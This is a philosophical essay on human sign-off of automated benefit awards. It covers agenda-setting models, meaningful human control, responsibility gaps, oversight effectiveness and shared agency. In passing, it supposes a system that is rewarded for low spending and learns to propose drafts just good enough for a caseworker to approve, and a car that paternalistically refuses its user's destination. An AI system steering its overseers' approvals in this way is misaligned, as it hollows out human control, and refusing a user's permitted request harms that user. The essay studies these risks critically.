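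None of these scholars was writing about officials who sign drafts, and Rousseau's worry about the initiative concerns laws, while Ruth's awards are decrees. But the structure is the same, in that one party words the question and another may answer only yes or no. On Scott's reading, an office that let the system decide which cases come up and what each draft contains would have given up the most important part of the decision, and Ruth's sign-off would not restore it. On Putterman's early position, a person can share fully in a decision whose terms others have set. His later position is more demanding, and would require that Ruth be able to object in words, suggest a different figure and have someone consider it. A screen with two buttons allows none of this. So neither side of the dispute, as it stood at the end of 2005, supports the claim that bare approval or refusal is enough.

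### Take it or leave it

The texts don't show how much a drafter can get past a gatekeeper who reads every word, but a 1978 model by the economist Thomas Romer and the political scientist Howard Rosenthal does. In the model, officials want a bigger budget than the voters do, and they put a single figure to the vote. If the voters reject it, spending goes to a fixed fallback level, known as the *reversion point*. The voters can compare the proposal only with this fallback, not with the budget they would like best, so the worse the fallback is for them, the bigger the budget the officials can get through.

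The same reasoning applies to a draft award. The figures here are invented to illustrate it. Ruth has read the file and thinks that 500 pounds a month is right. If she refuses the draft, the applicant is left with 100. Assume for now that an award differs from another only in its amount, that Ruth minds an award of 50 pounds too much exactly as she minds one of 50 pounds too little, that whoever designed the system knows what she thinks, and that her refusal ends the matter. If *d* is the amount that the applicant gets after a refusal, Ruth will approve a draft of *x* pounds whenever

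|*x* − 500| < |*d* − 500|,

that is, whenever the draft is closer to 500 than the fallback is. With a fallback of 100, which is 400 pounds away from the right figure, she prefers any award between 100 and 900 to refusing. A system built to save money can therefore propose 110, and she will approve it.

She has carefully compared 110 with 100 and correctly found that 110 is better for the applicant. An office that cared only about money would prefer that she refuse, since it would save another ten pounds. In this example, the office also wants the file closed and will pay ten pounds a month for that.

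If the system's builders wanted large awards, perhaps because a central government grant covered them, the system could propose £890 and Ruth would approve that too. The table shows the results for several fallbacks, with drafts in steps of ten pounds.

| If Ruth refuses, the applicant gets | Drafts Ruth approves | What a money-saving system gets approved | What a free-spending system gets approved |
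|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 110 to 890 | 110 | 890 |
| 400 | 410 to 590 | 410 | 590 |
| 500 | 500 only | 500 | 500 |
| 800 | 210 to 790 | 210 | 790 |

Ruth has the same opinion and the same two options in every row. If the applicant gets a provisional 400 pounds when she refuses, no award below 400 can pass, and the money-saving system has to offer almost four times as much as before. Whoever set that provisional payment has helped the applicant more than Ruth's veto could alone. But a generous fallback doesn't always help. Suppose an old award of 800 pounds continues until she approves a new one. She knows it is 300 pounds too high, so she will accept a cut to 210, which is 290 pounds too low and therefore slightly closer to the right amount.

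Ruth's log would show an approval for every one of these drafts, although she thought nearly all of them wrong. An organisation may therefore have a low override rate even when its staff disagree with its software.

### Relaxing the assumptions

The drafter needs to know very little about Ruth to get her to approve 110 pounds, because any caseworker who thinks the right award is above 105 will prefer 110 to 100. The drafter's uncertainty about her view protects her mainly against drafts that are too large. If her figure might be 400 rather than 500, she might reject anything from 700 upwards, so a system that favours high awards would risk rejection if it proposed 890.

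We can also drop the assumption that Ruth minds overpayment and underpayment equally. Most people would think it worse to leave a family 50 pounds short than to overpay it by 50, so suppose Ruth counts every pound of shortfall double. With a fallback of 100, the money-saving system still gets 110 approved, because both amounts are too low and 100 is lower. But if the old award of 800 would otherwise continue, the lowest reduced award she would accept rises from 210 to 360.

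The drafter gains more control over the outcome if awards differ in more than their amount. Suppose a draft offers the correct 500 pounds a month but starts payments in June, although the applicant was entitled to them from April. Ruth can't approve the amount and refuse the date. If refusing the draft leaves the applicant with 100 pounds a month, she will approve it, and the applicant will lose two months of payments. A right to divide the question, which Rousseau listed among the rights governments keep for themselves, would let her approve the amount now and send back only the date.

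In many offices, a refused file goes back and somebody writes another draft, so Ruth might refuse 110 in the hope of something better. Whether this works depends on who can wait longer. The applicant has rent due at the end of the month, whereas each month of delay saves the office money, so holding out could hurt the person Ruth is trying to help.

Another assumption of the model is that somebody has designed the drafts to exploit the fallback. A program that applies coded rules, as Avola does, proposes whatever the rules yield, whether or not a caseworker would have accepted less. If the rules are right and the records are current, the draft figure is 500 and Ruth gladly approves it. The drafting side still has the power to set the figure, but nobody is using it against her. The danger would grow if developers trained a system on past approvals and rewarded it for low spending, because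 it could then end up proposing 110 without anyone having planned it.

Every result so far also depends on Ruth being the approver. A veto sets a lower limit only if the person who holds it compares the draft with something, and Martin would approve 50 pounds as readily as 110.

Replacing Ruth with a panel that votes can weaken the check. Suppose managers from three districts, North, Centre and South, vote by majority on how to share 90,000 pounds. Each district starts with 30,000. A finance director makes all the proposals and wants to hand out as little as possible. He first proposes 31,000 for North, 31,000 for Centre and nothing for South, and North and Centre accept. Next he proposes 32,000 for North, nothing for Centre and 1,000 for South, and North and South accept. Finally he proposes nothing for North, 1,000 for Centre and 2,000 for South, and Centre and South accept. A majority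 gained in each vote, but the total fell from 90,000 pounds to 3,000.

These managers look only one step ahead, but looking further ahead doesn't always protect voters. *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Legislature* (Ali, Bernheim and colleagues, 2023) studies voters who do look ahead, facing an agenda-setter who can make one proposal after another but cannot commit in advance to any later one. It proves that she gets her favourite outcome in every equilibrium, whatever the starting point, as long as the voters' preferences meet a condition called manipulability. The condition holds when there are many ways to share something out, as with the three districts. It fails when Ruth decides alone on a single amount, because nobody can play her off against a colleague and every new draft she accepts has to be closer to 500 than the arrangement it replaces. Her veto is weak, but a series of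 drafts can't leave her worse off than when she started.

### Changing the figure

If Ruth may amend the draft, she writes in 500, and the fallback and the aims of the system's builders make no difference. Letting her amend it helps her more than any other change to the example, and may require adding only a text box.

But the box has to be easy to use. Suppose that to change a figure she must fill in a form and explain herself to her manager, and that she will do this only for an error of more than 60 pounds. The money-saving system can then propose 440, and she will let it stand. She still does far better than with only a veto, but the office keeps 60 pounds a month by making it tedious to change the figure.

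Denying voters the power to amend can be reasonable. *Plebiscites, Referendums, and Ballot Initiatives as Institutions of Popular Sovereignty* (2022) describes how Massachusetts put a draft constitution to its towns in 1779. Each clause needed the support of two-thirds of the voters, but town meetings could also consider amendments, so their votes often answered different questions and nobody could tell whether a given clause had passed. In 1791 the French politician Brissot proposed avoiding this problem by having local assemblies send in their amendments first, a convention revise the text, and citizens then vote yes or no on the final version.

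This reason for allowing only a yes or no doesn't apply to an office where one caseworker handles each file, because there are no votes to add up. The risk there is that Ruth may set 500 for one family while a colleague sets 450 for another just like it. That is a good reason to have someone compare amended awards afterwards, and perhaps to require a short explanation, but not to remove the text box, because without it the office could pay both families the same wrong amount.

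### What refusal is worth

In the example with a fallback of 100, refusal does not hurt the office but badly hurts the applicant, so Ruth's threat to refuse is empty. The citizens of Geneva had one refusal that did hurt the magistrates, which was refusing to elect new ones. *Written Letters from the Mountain*, the Société Jean-Jacques Rousseau's description of a surviving draft of the seventh letter, notes that Rousseau advised the citizens to do this if the old magistrates stubbornly exceeded their powers. Rejecting a bad law would only have left the magistrates in the same position, but by refusing elections the citizens could make the government need something from them.

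A benefits office could give its caseworkers' rejections some weight in similar ways. Whenever a caseworker rejects a draft, the office could pay the applicant a decent provisional amount from its own budget, so that it too has a reason to correct the error quickly. Or a rejection could stop all drafts of the same type until someone has found the fault. Either measure would shift some of the burden of a rejection from the applicant to those who control the drafting.

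Even then, Ruth can refuse only what reaches her. If the system turns down an applicant at the first screening and sends no draft, she has nothing to reject. The model that the Department for Work and Pensions is testing has some of this power, since a claim that it doesn't pick out for review may not be looked at again. *Plebiscites, Referendums, and Ballot Initiatives as Institutions of Popular Sovereignty* similarly points out that a government that calls a referendum itself has wide latitude over the subject and terms. The article prefers a scheme that Condorcet drafted in 1793, which would have let citizens propose laws and contest their representatives' decisions without waiting to be asked. It considers this scheme the closest fit to Rousseau's idea of sovereignty, although Rousseau designed no such procedure. For a caseworker, the equivalent would be the power to open a file that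 the system had closed.

The same article warns that a vote without a meaningful choice can make citizens complicit in what their government does. Ruth's approval of the 110 pounds has this effect. She had an aim, looked at the case and could have refused, so she did decide that this applicant should get 110 pounds rather than 100. But the office will record that she approved an award of 110 pounds, and an appeal panel reading the file two years later will take this to mean she thought it was enough to live on.

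A veto that Ruth is willing to use prevents any award she thinks is worse for the applicant than a refusal. If a refusal already pays about the right amount, that is nearly as good as setting the figure herself. But the drafter still chooses among all the awards she would rather sign than refuse, and when a refusal pays little, that choice is most of the decision. Ruth can fairly be asked why she preferred 110 pounds to 100, but whoever wrote the draft and whoever decided what a refusal would pay should explain why the applicant did not get 500.

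## What does meaningful human control require?

Suppose Martin approves the draft with the old rent figure, and the family falls behind on the rent and loses its home. Martin says the records had always been right before. The programmers say their program applied the rules correctly to the data it received. The clerks who keep the records say nobody told them that awards depended on last month's tenancy agreements. If all this is true, there may be nobody the family can fairly blame. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven designed their account of meaningful human control to prevent such responsibility gaps.

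In the best-known argument about these gaps, the philosopher Robert Sparrow asked in 2007 who would be responsible if a weapon that picks its own targets did something we would normally call a war crime. According to Veluwenkamp (2022), Sparrow considered the designers and programmers, the commanding officer and the machine itself, and found each answer unattractive. He concluded that armies should not use such weapons, because the rules for fighting a just war require that someone can be held responsible for the deaths in it.

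Civilian systems raise the same problem. In 2018 a self-driving car operated by Uber killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg. Kozlovski (2025), in *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*, lists candidates for blame, including the car's designers, the software engineers, the test driver, Uber and the legislators who allowed such cars on public roads. In a responsibility gap, there are several such candidates, but each seems to lack the knowledge or control that blame normally requires. Kozlovski adds that arbitrarily naming the driver or an engineer as responsible would not solve this. The person named needs training for the role and a practical way to carry it out.

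### Guidance control

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven take their idea of control from the debate about free will. Some philosophers think people are responsible only if their decisions escape the influence of genes, brains and upbringing. *Compatibilists* think people can be responsible for actions that have ordinary causes, provided the causes work in the right way. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven take no side in the wider debate, but compatibilism suits their purpose because it makes responsibility depend on how a decision comes about. People might then still be responsible for a decision when the process includes a machine. If responsibility needed a special human power of choice, handing a decision to a machine would remove responsibility for it.

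They build on a 1998 book by John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, who hold that a person is responsible for an action when she has *guidance control* over it. She has guidance control when the mechanism that leads to the action is her own and responds to reasons.

A mechanism responds to reasons if, across a good range of situations, a person using it would recognise a strong reason to act differently and act on it. A man with agoraphobia may recognise that he ought to rescue someone in the street, which he could do without serious risk, but fail to act on that reason because his phobia keeps him indoors. A mechanism is a person's own if she has taken responsibility for it. To do so, she must believe, on good evidence, that her decisions affect the world and that other people may praise or blame her for them. Someone who has been brainwashed may respond very well to reasons that are somebody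 else's rather than their own.

Martin's case shows why Fischer and Ravizza speak of mechanisms. He can tell a right award from a wrong one, but his routine of clicking until the queue is empty doesn't respond to reasons about awards. That doesn't excuse him. A drunk driver can't respond properly to the road either, but we still blame him because he was sober when he chose to drink, knowing that he would drive. If Martin chose his routine freely, that choice makes him responsible. If his manager forced it on him, the manager bears at least some of the responsibility.

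### Tracking and tracing

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extend this idea of a mechanism beyond one person's mind. When a caseworker decides with the help of software, the program, the records and the screen are all part of the mechanism that produces the award. They then judge the whole arrangement by the criteria Fischer and Ravizza apply to a person.

The idea of responding to reasons becomes a condition called *tracking*, which requires a decision-making system to "demonstrably and verifiably be responsive to the human moral reasons relevant in the circumstances", however many layers of software or machinery separate a person from the final effect. The system must also respond to the relevant facts. The term "tracking" comes from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge, in which you know something only if you would not believe it if it were false.

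A system can give right answers without tracking anything relevant. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe an image classifier that learned to tell wolves from huskies. It did well only because most of the wolves in its training photographs had snow behind them, and it would have called a husky in the snow a wolf. The benefits system has a similar fault because it responds to last year's rent. It still gets the award right for every family whose rent hasn't changed, so it may look accurate for months.

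The office can test for this by changing the rent in a copy of a file and seeing whether the draft changes. It can test the system's response to human reasons in much the same way. Suppose parliament decides in April that childcare costs should count towards an award, but the supplier doesn't update the program until October. For those six months, the system still tracks the lawmakers' earlier reasons.

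Under this condition, the system must track human reasons, but these can be a designer's or a legislator's rather than those of the person at the screen. They needn't be good reasons either. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven imagine a commander who knows that a weapon can't comply with the laws of war and uses it anyway, to gain an advantage. They count the weapon as under meaningful human control, because it does what she wants and she is plainly to blame. The same would be true of the benefits system if an official knowingly ran it on old rents to save money, so there would be no responsibility gap, but the family would be no better off.

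Ownership of the mechanism becomes *tracing*, which requires that a system's actions be "traceable to a proper moral understanding on the part of" at least one person involved in designing or using it. That person must understand, or be in a position to understand, what the system can do, what effects it might have, and that "others may have legitimate moral reactions toward them" because of what the system does and their own role in it.

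Because one person has to meet both parts of the condition, an organisation can fail it without anyone intending harm. In Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's military example, the programmers know the weapon's limits but assume that the commanders are responsible for its use. The commanders accept that responsibility but overestimate what the weapon can do because they lack training. In the benefits office, the programmers may know that rent figures lag by a month and expect caseworkers to check them, while the caseworkers know that they are responsible for each award but believe that the figures are current.

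On this account, people also have duties before anything has gone wrong. A pilot should check, or have someone else check, that the plane's automatic systems will let him do what he ought to do in an emergency. If he could have checked but didn't, he may be responsible when the system later leaves him no way to avoid a collision. Designers must not make such checks unduly difficult. The designers of a benefits program would better meet that duty if the program showed the date of each rent figure and not only the amount.

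### Is sign-off sufficient, or even necessary?

Suppose an agency worker starts approving awards an hour after joining the office. She doesn't know what the program does with a file, or that anyone might hold her to account for the result. No award goes out without her approval, but she fails both parts of tracing. The office might still pass, since tracing requires only one suitable person, and a manager may know the program well and accept responsibility for it. In that case the control comes from the manager, and the agency worker's approval adds nothing to it.

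Martin is harder to classify because he has had the training. Tracing, read literally, requires that he be in a position to understand what the system can do, which he is, but not that he open the file. He could therefore satisfy tracing for an award he never considered. Tracking is missing, however, because a change in the rent changes the award when Ruth is at the desk but not when Martin is. On this account, a caseworker's judgment matters because it helps keep awards responsive to the facts, and an automatic link to an up-to-date register of tenancies might do that just as well.

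An approver who pays attention can still lack meaningful control if she can't find out why the system recommends what it does. Kozlovski discusses a case from Baum, Mantel and colleagues (2022) in which Herbert, who makes the final hiring decisions at his company, rejects an applicant called April on a system's recommendation. The system is biased against Black women, but it is officially accredited and Herbert reasonably trusts it. Kozlovski concludes that Herbert is not directly responsible for the discrimination in any of three senses. He doesn't deserve blame, because he didn't know what he was doing to April. He can explain why he followed the system, but not why it recommended rejecting her. And the decision doesn't express his own values.

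Fischer and Ravizza's theory distinguishes Herbert from someone who settles a matter by tossing a coin. The coin-tosser can't blame the coin, because he knows exactly what sort of procedure he is relying on, whereas Herbert doesn't. Martin is like the coin-tosser if he knows that the records are often out of date, and like Herbert if he has good reason to think they are current.

Explanations from the system would have helped Herbert, and many authors recommend them. Santoni de Sio, whom Kozlovski quotes, thinks explainable algorithms are neither necessary nor sufficient to close responsibility gaps. The agency worker could read a clear explanation of each award and still not know that she was answerable for it.

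Sign-off may not be necessary either. Suppose the office uses the program each April to raise several thousand existing awards by a percentage that parliament has set. Helen, a senior official, has tested the program on old files. She knows that it mishandles households whose members have changed, so she has it send those files to a caseworker. She understands that she will answer for any mistakes. If the percentage or a household changed, the awards would change too. The April adjustment therefore seems to satisfy both conditions, although no human looks at most of the awards.

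Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven argue that, in principle, even control over weapons doesn't require a person to be close to the effect in time or space. They disagree with critics who want a human decision shortly before each attack, but they doubt that existing military procedures give commanders enough understanding. Wood (2025) argues that armies can permissibly use even unsupervised weapons while keeping clear lines of responsibility and control.

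Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven call tracking and tracing necessary conditions, but do not claim that the two together are always enough. Someone who thinks a person should approve every award can therefore accept both and add approval as a third condition. That condition would need a justification other than responsibility, because Helen is already responsible for the April awards. One possible argument is that a system can track a person's reasons without that person having willed the result.

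### Near and distant reasons

The people involved in a system have many reasons, which often conflict. In *Meaningful human control as reason-responsiveness*, Mecacci and Santoni de Sio (2019) arrange these reasons on a scale from near to distant. When a self-driving car steers right, the nearest reason may be that the driver intends to leave the motorway. More distant ones are that she wants to get home, to go to bed early and to do well at work the next day. Norms and laws that reflect other people's aims also lie at the distant end.

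They suggest that such a car should follow the nearest reason that doesn't conflict with a more distant one. In their example, Lucy wants to drive manually, and the car lets her. When she fails to slow down for an obstruction, the car takes back control because her wish now conflicts with the more distant aim of safety.

If the benefits office followed this rule, Martin's wish to close a file would count only as long as it didn't defeat the law's aim of helping people pay their rent, which seems right. But the rule might also let a finance ministry's wish to cut spending override Ruth's wish to get one family's award right, because the ministry's wish is more distant. A reason's distance doesn't show how much it should count. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio acknowledge that reasonable people may disagree about which distant reasons a system should track.

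Veluwenkamp thinks the scale is useful but that researchers have placed the wrong things on it. They have mostly listed intentions and plans, which are close to *motivating reasons*, the considerations that lead someone to act. He argues that a system should instead track *normative reasons*, the facts that count in favour of an action. If Ruth approves an award because she believes the rent is 400 pounds, that belief is part of her motivating reason. If the rent is actually 550 pounds, she has a normative reason to award more, whether or not she knows it. Veluwenkamp argues that Fischer and Ravizza must have normative reasons in mind, because a drug addict has plenty of motives but lacks the ability to act on his good reasons for stopping.

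This reading seems to reverse the verdict on the commander. Her weapon responds to what she wants, but the facts count against the attack, so a weapon that carries it out doesn't track normative reasons. The benefits system would also not be under meaningful human control when the official runs it on old rent figures to save money, even if it does exactly what she wants.

Kozlovski worries that Veluwenkamp's reading could make machines paternalistic. A gambling addict might tell his car to take him to a casino, where he plans to gamble away his child's college fund. A car that tracked only normative reasons might refuse, and Kozlovski doubts that it should.

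Veluwenkamp also shows that tracking may not reveal who is responsible. Supporters of the account had hoped to learn who controls a system by finding out whose reasons it follows. But a family's inability to pay its rent gives anyone who could help a reason to do so, including Ruth, a programmer or a minister. Philosophers call such reasons *agent-neutral*, and on some moral theories, including classical utilitarianism, all moral reasons are of this kind. So the system's response to the family's need doesn't show that it is following Ruth's reasons in particular.

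He sees three options for supporters of the account. They could deny that all moral reasons are agent-neutral, return to motivating reasons, or use only tracing, not tracking, to assign responsibility. He prefers the last, which seems the easiest to accept because it rules out no moral theory. Under that option, an office can't cite the accuracy of its awards as evidence that its caseworkers controlled them.

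### From conditions to design

Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues (2022) proposed properties that designers can build into a system. One, as Kozlovski describes it, is an explicit "moral operational design domain", which sets moral limits on where a system may act and which reasons it considers. A car might have to stay off lawns except in an emergency, and ignore its passenger's reasons for choosing a destination. That would answer the worry about the casino. A benefits office might similarly bar its program from drafting an award when two records show different rents, or from considering how an applicant spends her money.

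Calvert offers designers a more general procedure, based on nine principles. Besides tracking and tracing, they include involving a broad range of people in design and evaluation, making clear what the human and the machine each do, and having a backup in case control fails. He then sorts everyone who can influence the system into layers. In the benefits office, the caseworker and the program would be at the centre. The supplier, the trainers and the record keepers would be in the next layer, with the ministry, the regulator and the public further out.

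Such a map helps after a mistake because it shows more places to intervene than the approve button. After the family with the old rent figure lost its home, the trainers could warn caseworkers that records lag, the supplier could display the date of each figure, and the ministry could make landlords report increases. Calvert concedes that the framework captures tracking less easily than tracing. Someone still has to define the relevant reasons for each system and check that it responds to them. This is a serious limitation, since a system with a complete chain of responsible people can still pay the wrong award. Much of the practical work concerns vehicles, including Suryana's (2026) *Operationalising Meaningful Human Control for Reason-Responsive Decision-Making in Automated Vehicles*.

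### When reasons don't settle the matter

Suppose the office has only enough left in its hardship fund for one grant. One applicant faces eviction in four weeks but could stay with her sister. Another has a secure tenancy but lives with a baby in a flat full of mould. Perhaps neither has the stronger claim. Their claims don't seem exactly equal either. If they were, any small advantage, such as having applied a day earlier, would settle the matter, and it doesn't.

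Kozlovski calls this *reasons underdetermination*. The reasons make both choices acceptable, but they don't make one better than the other or the two equally good. Following the philosopher Joseph Raz, he thinks such choices are common. Raz's example was the choice between a career in law and one as a clarinettist.

Kozlovski argues that none of the refinements of tracking handles these cases. Normative reasons often leave a choice open themselves. Moral limits on a system narrow the options but don't rank those that remain. Giving every reason a number could produce a ranking, but it would require a common unit for measuring mould against eviction. A designer could invent one, and the program might then prefer the first applicant by 0.71 to 0.68, although that ranking wasn't in anyone's reasons.

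The problem affects tracing too, because people who answer for a choice need to be able to justify it. The program's stated reason for choosing the first applicant may be that she faces eviction. That is a good reason to help her, but it doesn't explain why the office helped her instead of the mother with the baby, so a caseworker can't justify the choice to the mother by repeating it.

Kozlovski leaves the solution to future research but describes several possibilities. The office could adopt a more exact definition of hardship, accepting that the choice is somewhat arbitrary. The philosopher Ruth Chang holds that when two options are "on a par", a person can give herself a reason to choose one by committing to it. Others would have the system make no recommendation in such cases, though this would make the system much less useful if there are many of them.

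A defender of tracking could reply that a grant to either applicant satisfies the condition, because neither goes against the relevant reasons. That reply seems sound, and it suggests that the account is incomplete rather than mistaken. But which applicant gets the money still depends on either a number chosen by a designer or a person looking at the two claims. A caseworker can therefore contribute something that better tracking could not.

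Sign-off is a poor way to get that contribution. If the screen shows a draft grant to the first applicant, Ruth will find nothing wrong with it and approve it. Kozlovski warns that decision-makers in this position may be reluctant to contest a recommendation and may stop feeling that the decision is theirs. Ruth would do better to see both applications before the system recommends either.

### Two objections

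Some critics think the term "meaningful human control" has too many meanings to guide anyone. Robbins has examined its three words one by one, and Liu and Xu (2025), in *Human-controllable AI*, cite him when they say that the term has no universally accepted definition. Their chapter credits the concept to Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven and gives its main principle as humans having the final say over lethal choices, but the account those two philosophers published does not require a human decision on each attack. A designer who followed Liu and Xu's principle might add an approve button that a designer working from the philosophers' tracking and tracing conditions would leave out.

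Abbink and colleagues accept that the exact meaning remains open, and say that their handbook on the subject doesn't aim to settle it. A better reply is that the objection applies more to the phrase than to the two conditions. Both conditions can be tested definitely, the first by changing the rent in a copied file and the second by asking whether any one person both knows the program's limits and expects to answer for its results. The conditions still contain vague words, since the reasons must be "relevant" and the response to them good enough, and Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven say that both depend on the context. Engineers have the same problem with "safe", and handle it by writing a specification for each product. But the objection does show that a contract or regulation requires very little if it calls for meaningful human control without further detail.

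The other objection is that responsibility gaps may not exist. If the family lost its home because someone neglected a check she should have made, she is to blame. If everybody took reasonable care and the landlord's letter got lost in the post, the eviction was a misfortune and nobody deserves blame. The family can blame anyone who deserves it in both cases, so neither leaves a responsibility gap. Hindriks and Veluwenkamp, who have questioned whether these gaps are real, suggest that the problem may instead be a gap in control.

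The account can still hold after this change. Kozlovski describes it as neutral on whether responsibility gaps are possible, and Veluwenkamp says that meaningful human control would matter even if such gaps were impossible, because the right person would still need the kind of control that responsibility requires. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven themselves say that tracing has a purpose beyond finding someone to blame afterwards, since it requires people who are able and motivated to prevent harm. In the case of the lost letter, the office would then have to ask who could have noticed that the rent figure was a year old, and whether that person had any way to stop the award.

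## What makes a reviewer a party to the decision rather than a check on it?

Ruth and Martin's colleague Nadia would have caught the old rent figure at once. She compares every draft with the file and with the office's written standard for working out awards, and when the office plants errors in the queue, she finds nearly all of them. She does this because she thinks two families in the same position should get the same money, not because she wants a good score. She thinks they will get it only if somebody holds every award to one standard.

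Suppose all three get the same file. The applicant has left her husband and rents a friend's spare room for 300 pounds a month. They have no written agreement, but the applicant's bank statements show the payments. Suppose also that the law gives help to anyone who has to pay rent, but the office's standard counts rent only if there is a written tenancy agreement. The system therefore drafts an award with nothing for housing.

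Martin approves the draft, as he approves everything. Nadia looks for a tenancy agreement, finds none, confirms that the draft follows the standard and approves it too. Ruth asks what the payment is for. It is meant to help people with little money keep their homes, this applicant appears to pay rent, and a tenancy agreement is only one way of proving it. She stops the draft and asks the policy team, which wrote the standard, to accept bank statements as well. Suppose this office requires the team to consider such requests and give reasons for its answers.

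Ruth has reopened a decision the policy team took earlier, while Nadia has made sure that an award agrees with it. Nadia may still be the better caseworker on most days, and Ruth may be wrong about this file, since two friends could invent a rent and pass the money back in cash.

### Effective oversight

Much of the work on human oversight helps explain how an office could turn someone like Martin into someone like Nadia. In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) take the main purpose of oversight to be reducing risk, and ask what a person needs in order to do that reliably.

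This account sets four conditions for effective oversight. The overseer needs *causal power*, the ability to make a relevant difference, which she lacks if the stop button is broken or everyone ignores what she does. She needs *epistemic access*, which is enough knowledge of the risk and of how to avert it. She needs *self-control*, the ability to choose any course open to her and carry it through, which she can lose if the job is so dull that a normal person's mind would wander. She also needs *fitting intentions*. A racist who oversees a university admissions system might meet the other three conditions and still overrule the system whenever it ranks people of colour highly. On this account, the first three conditions make a person morally responsible for dealing with the risk, so an effective overseer is a morally responsible one who also wants to do the job.

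Martin has power over the awards and can open the file with one click. He mainly lacks the intention, and Sterz and colleagues give two reasons why someone might lose it. Reviewers who have to file a report after every override may stop overriding when they can't think of a good explanation. A long run without trouble can also produce what psychologists call learned carelessness. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) adds that designers may be unable to stop people with bad intentions, but that satisfying work could make good intentions more likely.

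Nadia meets all four conditions. Whether an intention is fitting depends on the role, and the office has given her the role of catching drafts that depart from its standard. The office could define her role more broadly, so that she looks out for the risk that somebody can't pay the rent, but the four conditions don't require this. Sterz and colleagues treat "effective" and "meaningful" oversight as synonyms. It may help to keep the words apart, because Nadia's oversight is effective even though she has no say in what the standard should be.

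A reviewer can oversee a whole system and still be only a check on its decisions, so the wider scope of Ruth's oversight doesn't fully explain how her role differs from Nadia's. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, separate real-time oversight, in which someone corrects single outputs, from systemic oversight, in which someone retrains the system or changes the task or the organisation around it. Nadia works at the first level, and Ruth's request reaches the second. But an auditor who compares a year's error rates with a target someone else set, and orders retraining when they rise, also works at the second level and is still only a check, as Nadia is, though on thousands of awards at once.

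Baum and Laux define an overseer as someone outside the decision. In that role, a person is not a necessary link in the process that produces the decision, even if she also holds another role that is. This matches the ordinary idea of a check. But we can't use this definition to identify who is a party, because Martin's click is a necessary link in every award and he contributes nothing to their content.

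### Matching a will and exercising it

Tracking, the condition that a system respond to the relevant human reasons and facts, doesn't distinguish Nadia from Ruth either. Nadia helps make the awards track the policy team's reasons by correcting drafts that depart from the standard.

Suppose the team agrees to accept bank statements, and the supplier improves the system until its drafts match what Ruth would have awarded in every file. The drafts would still match if the facts were different. Ruth then goes on leave for a month. The awards made while she is away fit her reasons, but it would be odd to say that she decided them.

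Rousseau holds in *That Sovereignty Is Inalienable* that a will cannot be transferred. If he is right, the month's awards agree with her will but are not an exercise of it.

A defender of tracking can reasonably ask why the drafts match. If Ruth wrote the standard herself, tested the system on old files and can change it whenever she likes, the system is to her roughly what a walker's feet are to the walker. Rousseau's account of will and power doesn't require the power to be part of the person's body. So when a system fits someone's reasons because she made it do so, the contrast between tracking and willing mostly disappears. The remaining question is how far she can will awards in cases she never thought of.

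The contrast holds even if the supplier built a good system without consulting Ruth. Its drafts would fit her reasons just as well, but they would carry out the will of whoever set the system's aims. The same is true of the awards that Nadia protects.

The defender can also say that Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven proposed tracking as a condition of control and responsibility, not as a test of who decided. That is fair, so Rousseau gives no reason to reject their account. An office makes a mistake only if it cites a system's tracking of good reasons as proof that its caseworkers take part in the awards.

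### Deciding together

If Ruth shares a decision with the policy team, we need to know what makes it shared. The answer can affect more than how we describe the office. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Shared Agency*, laws made by everyone acting together have a different status from laws one person imposes.

Bratman (2022), in *A Planning Theory of Acting Together*, explains shared intention in terms of how individuals plan. Suppose two people share an intention to travel to Boston together. Each intends that they both make the trip, and that it come about partly through the other's intention, which rules out taking the other there in the trunk of a car. Each also intends that their detailed plans fit together and that they respond to each other on the way. If they need each other's help with boarding, for example, each will keep to the plan only as long as the other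 does. All of this is more or less in the open between them.

Bratman claims that these five elements are enough for a shared intention, but not that every shared intention has them. He also explains how I can intend what *we* will do when each of us controls only herself. If your intention depends on mine, and I know it, I can be fairly confident that we will both go as long as I still intend us to.

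The two travellers may have different reasons for going. Similarly, Ruth may care about applicants while the policy team worries about losing appeals, and they can still intend to settle together what counts as proof of rent. If the team files her requests without reading them, it fails to respond to her and they no longer share that intention. The manager who reversed Ruth's rejection and logged the award as approved by her acted more like a traveller who forces the other into the trunk.

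On Bratman's account, however, Martin and Nadia may also be acting with others, as Ruth is. Martin and his manager may share an intention to clear the queue by five o'clock, and that intention could have all five of Bratman's elements. Nadia and the policy team may share an intention to apply the standard evenly. It is therefore more useful to ask what each person's shared intention is. Ruth and the team are settling what the office will accept as proof. In Nadia's case, that was settled before she opened the file.

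Gilbert (2022), in *A Simple Theory of Acting Together*, thinks acting together involves more than having intentions that fit together. In her example, José and Marta are walking to the bank. If he stops halfway, she has the standing to demand an explanation and rebuke him, which a passer-by lacks. If he wants to go home, he needs her agreement. Yet neither has to want to reach the bank. Marta may be planning a quarrel that will end the walk, while José plans to complain about his knee.

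Gilbert explains all this by a *joint commitment*. Each party openly expresses readiness to join the other in a commitment to endorse a goal "as a body", so that their combined actions resemble those of a single person with that goal. Neither can cancel the commitment alone. They act together when each tries to promote the goal in light of this commitment.

If the staff of the benefits office are jointly committed to paying people what the law gives them, Martin is bound by that commitment even though he doesn't care about it. He isn't acting on it when he clears the queue, so his colleagues have standing to rebuke him. Similarly, if Ruth and the policy team are jointly committed to getting the standard right, she can demand an answer when they ignore her. Good intentions alone wouldn't entitle her to one. Nadia's job is only to report mismatches, so she has no such complaint if the office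 decides to stop checking for some of them.

Bratman denies that sharing an intention always brings obligations. He thinks the members of a string quartet could play together even if they all insisted that they owed one another nothing. *Intuitions about joint commitment* reports a related dispute about Pam and Ned, who intend to climb to the top together until Ned changes his mind. Gilbert holds that Ned could not cancel their intention by himself. Bratman replies that once Ned has changed his mind, he and Pam no longer share an intention.

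Suppose a new head of policy decides to ignore caseworkers' requests. On Gilbert's theory, she has broken a commitment, and Ruth can hold her to account for it. On Bratman's, the shared intention has ended, so Ruth needs another ground for complaint, such as a promise. A written rule that the policy team must answer gives Ruth a ground for complaint on either view, so the office doesn't have to settle the dispute.

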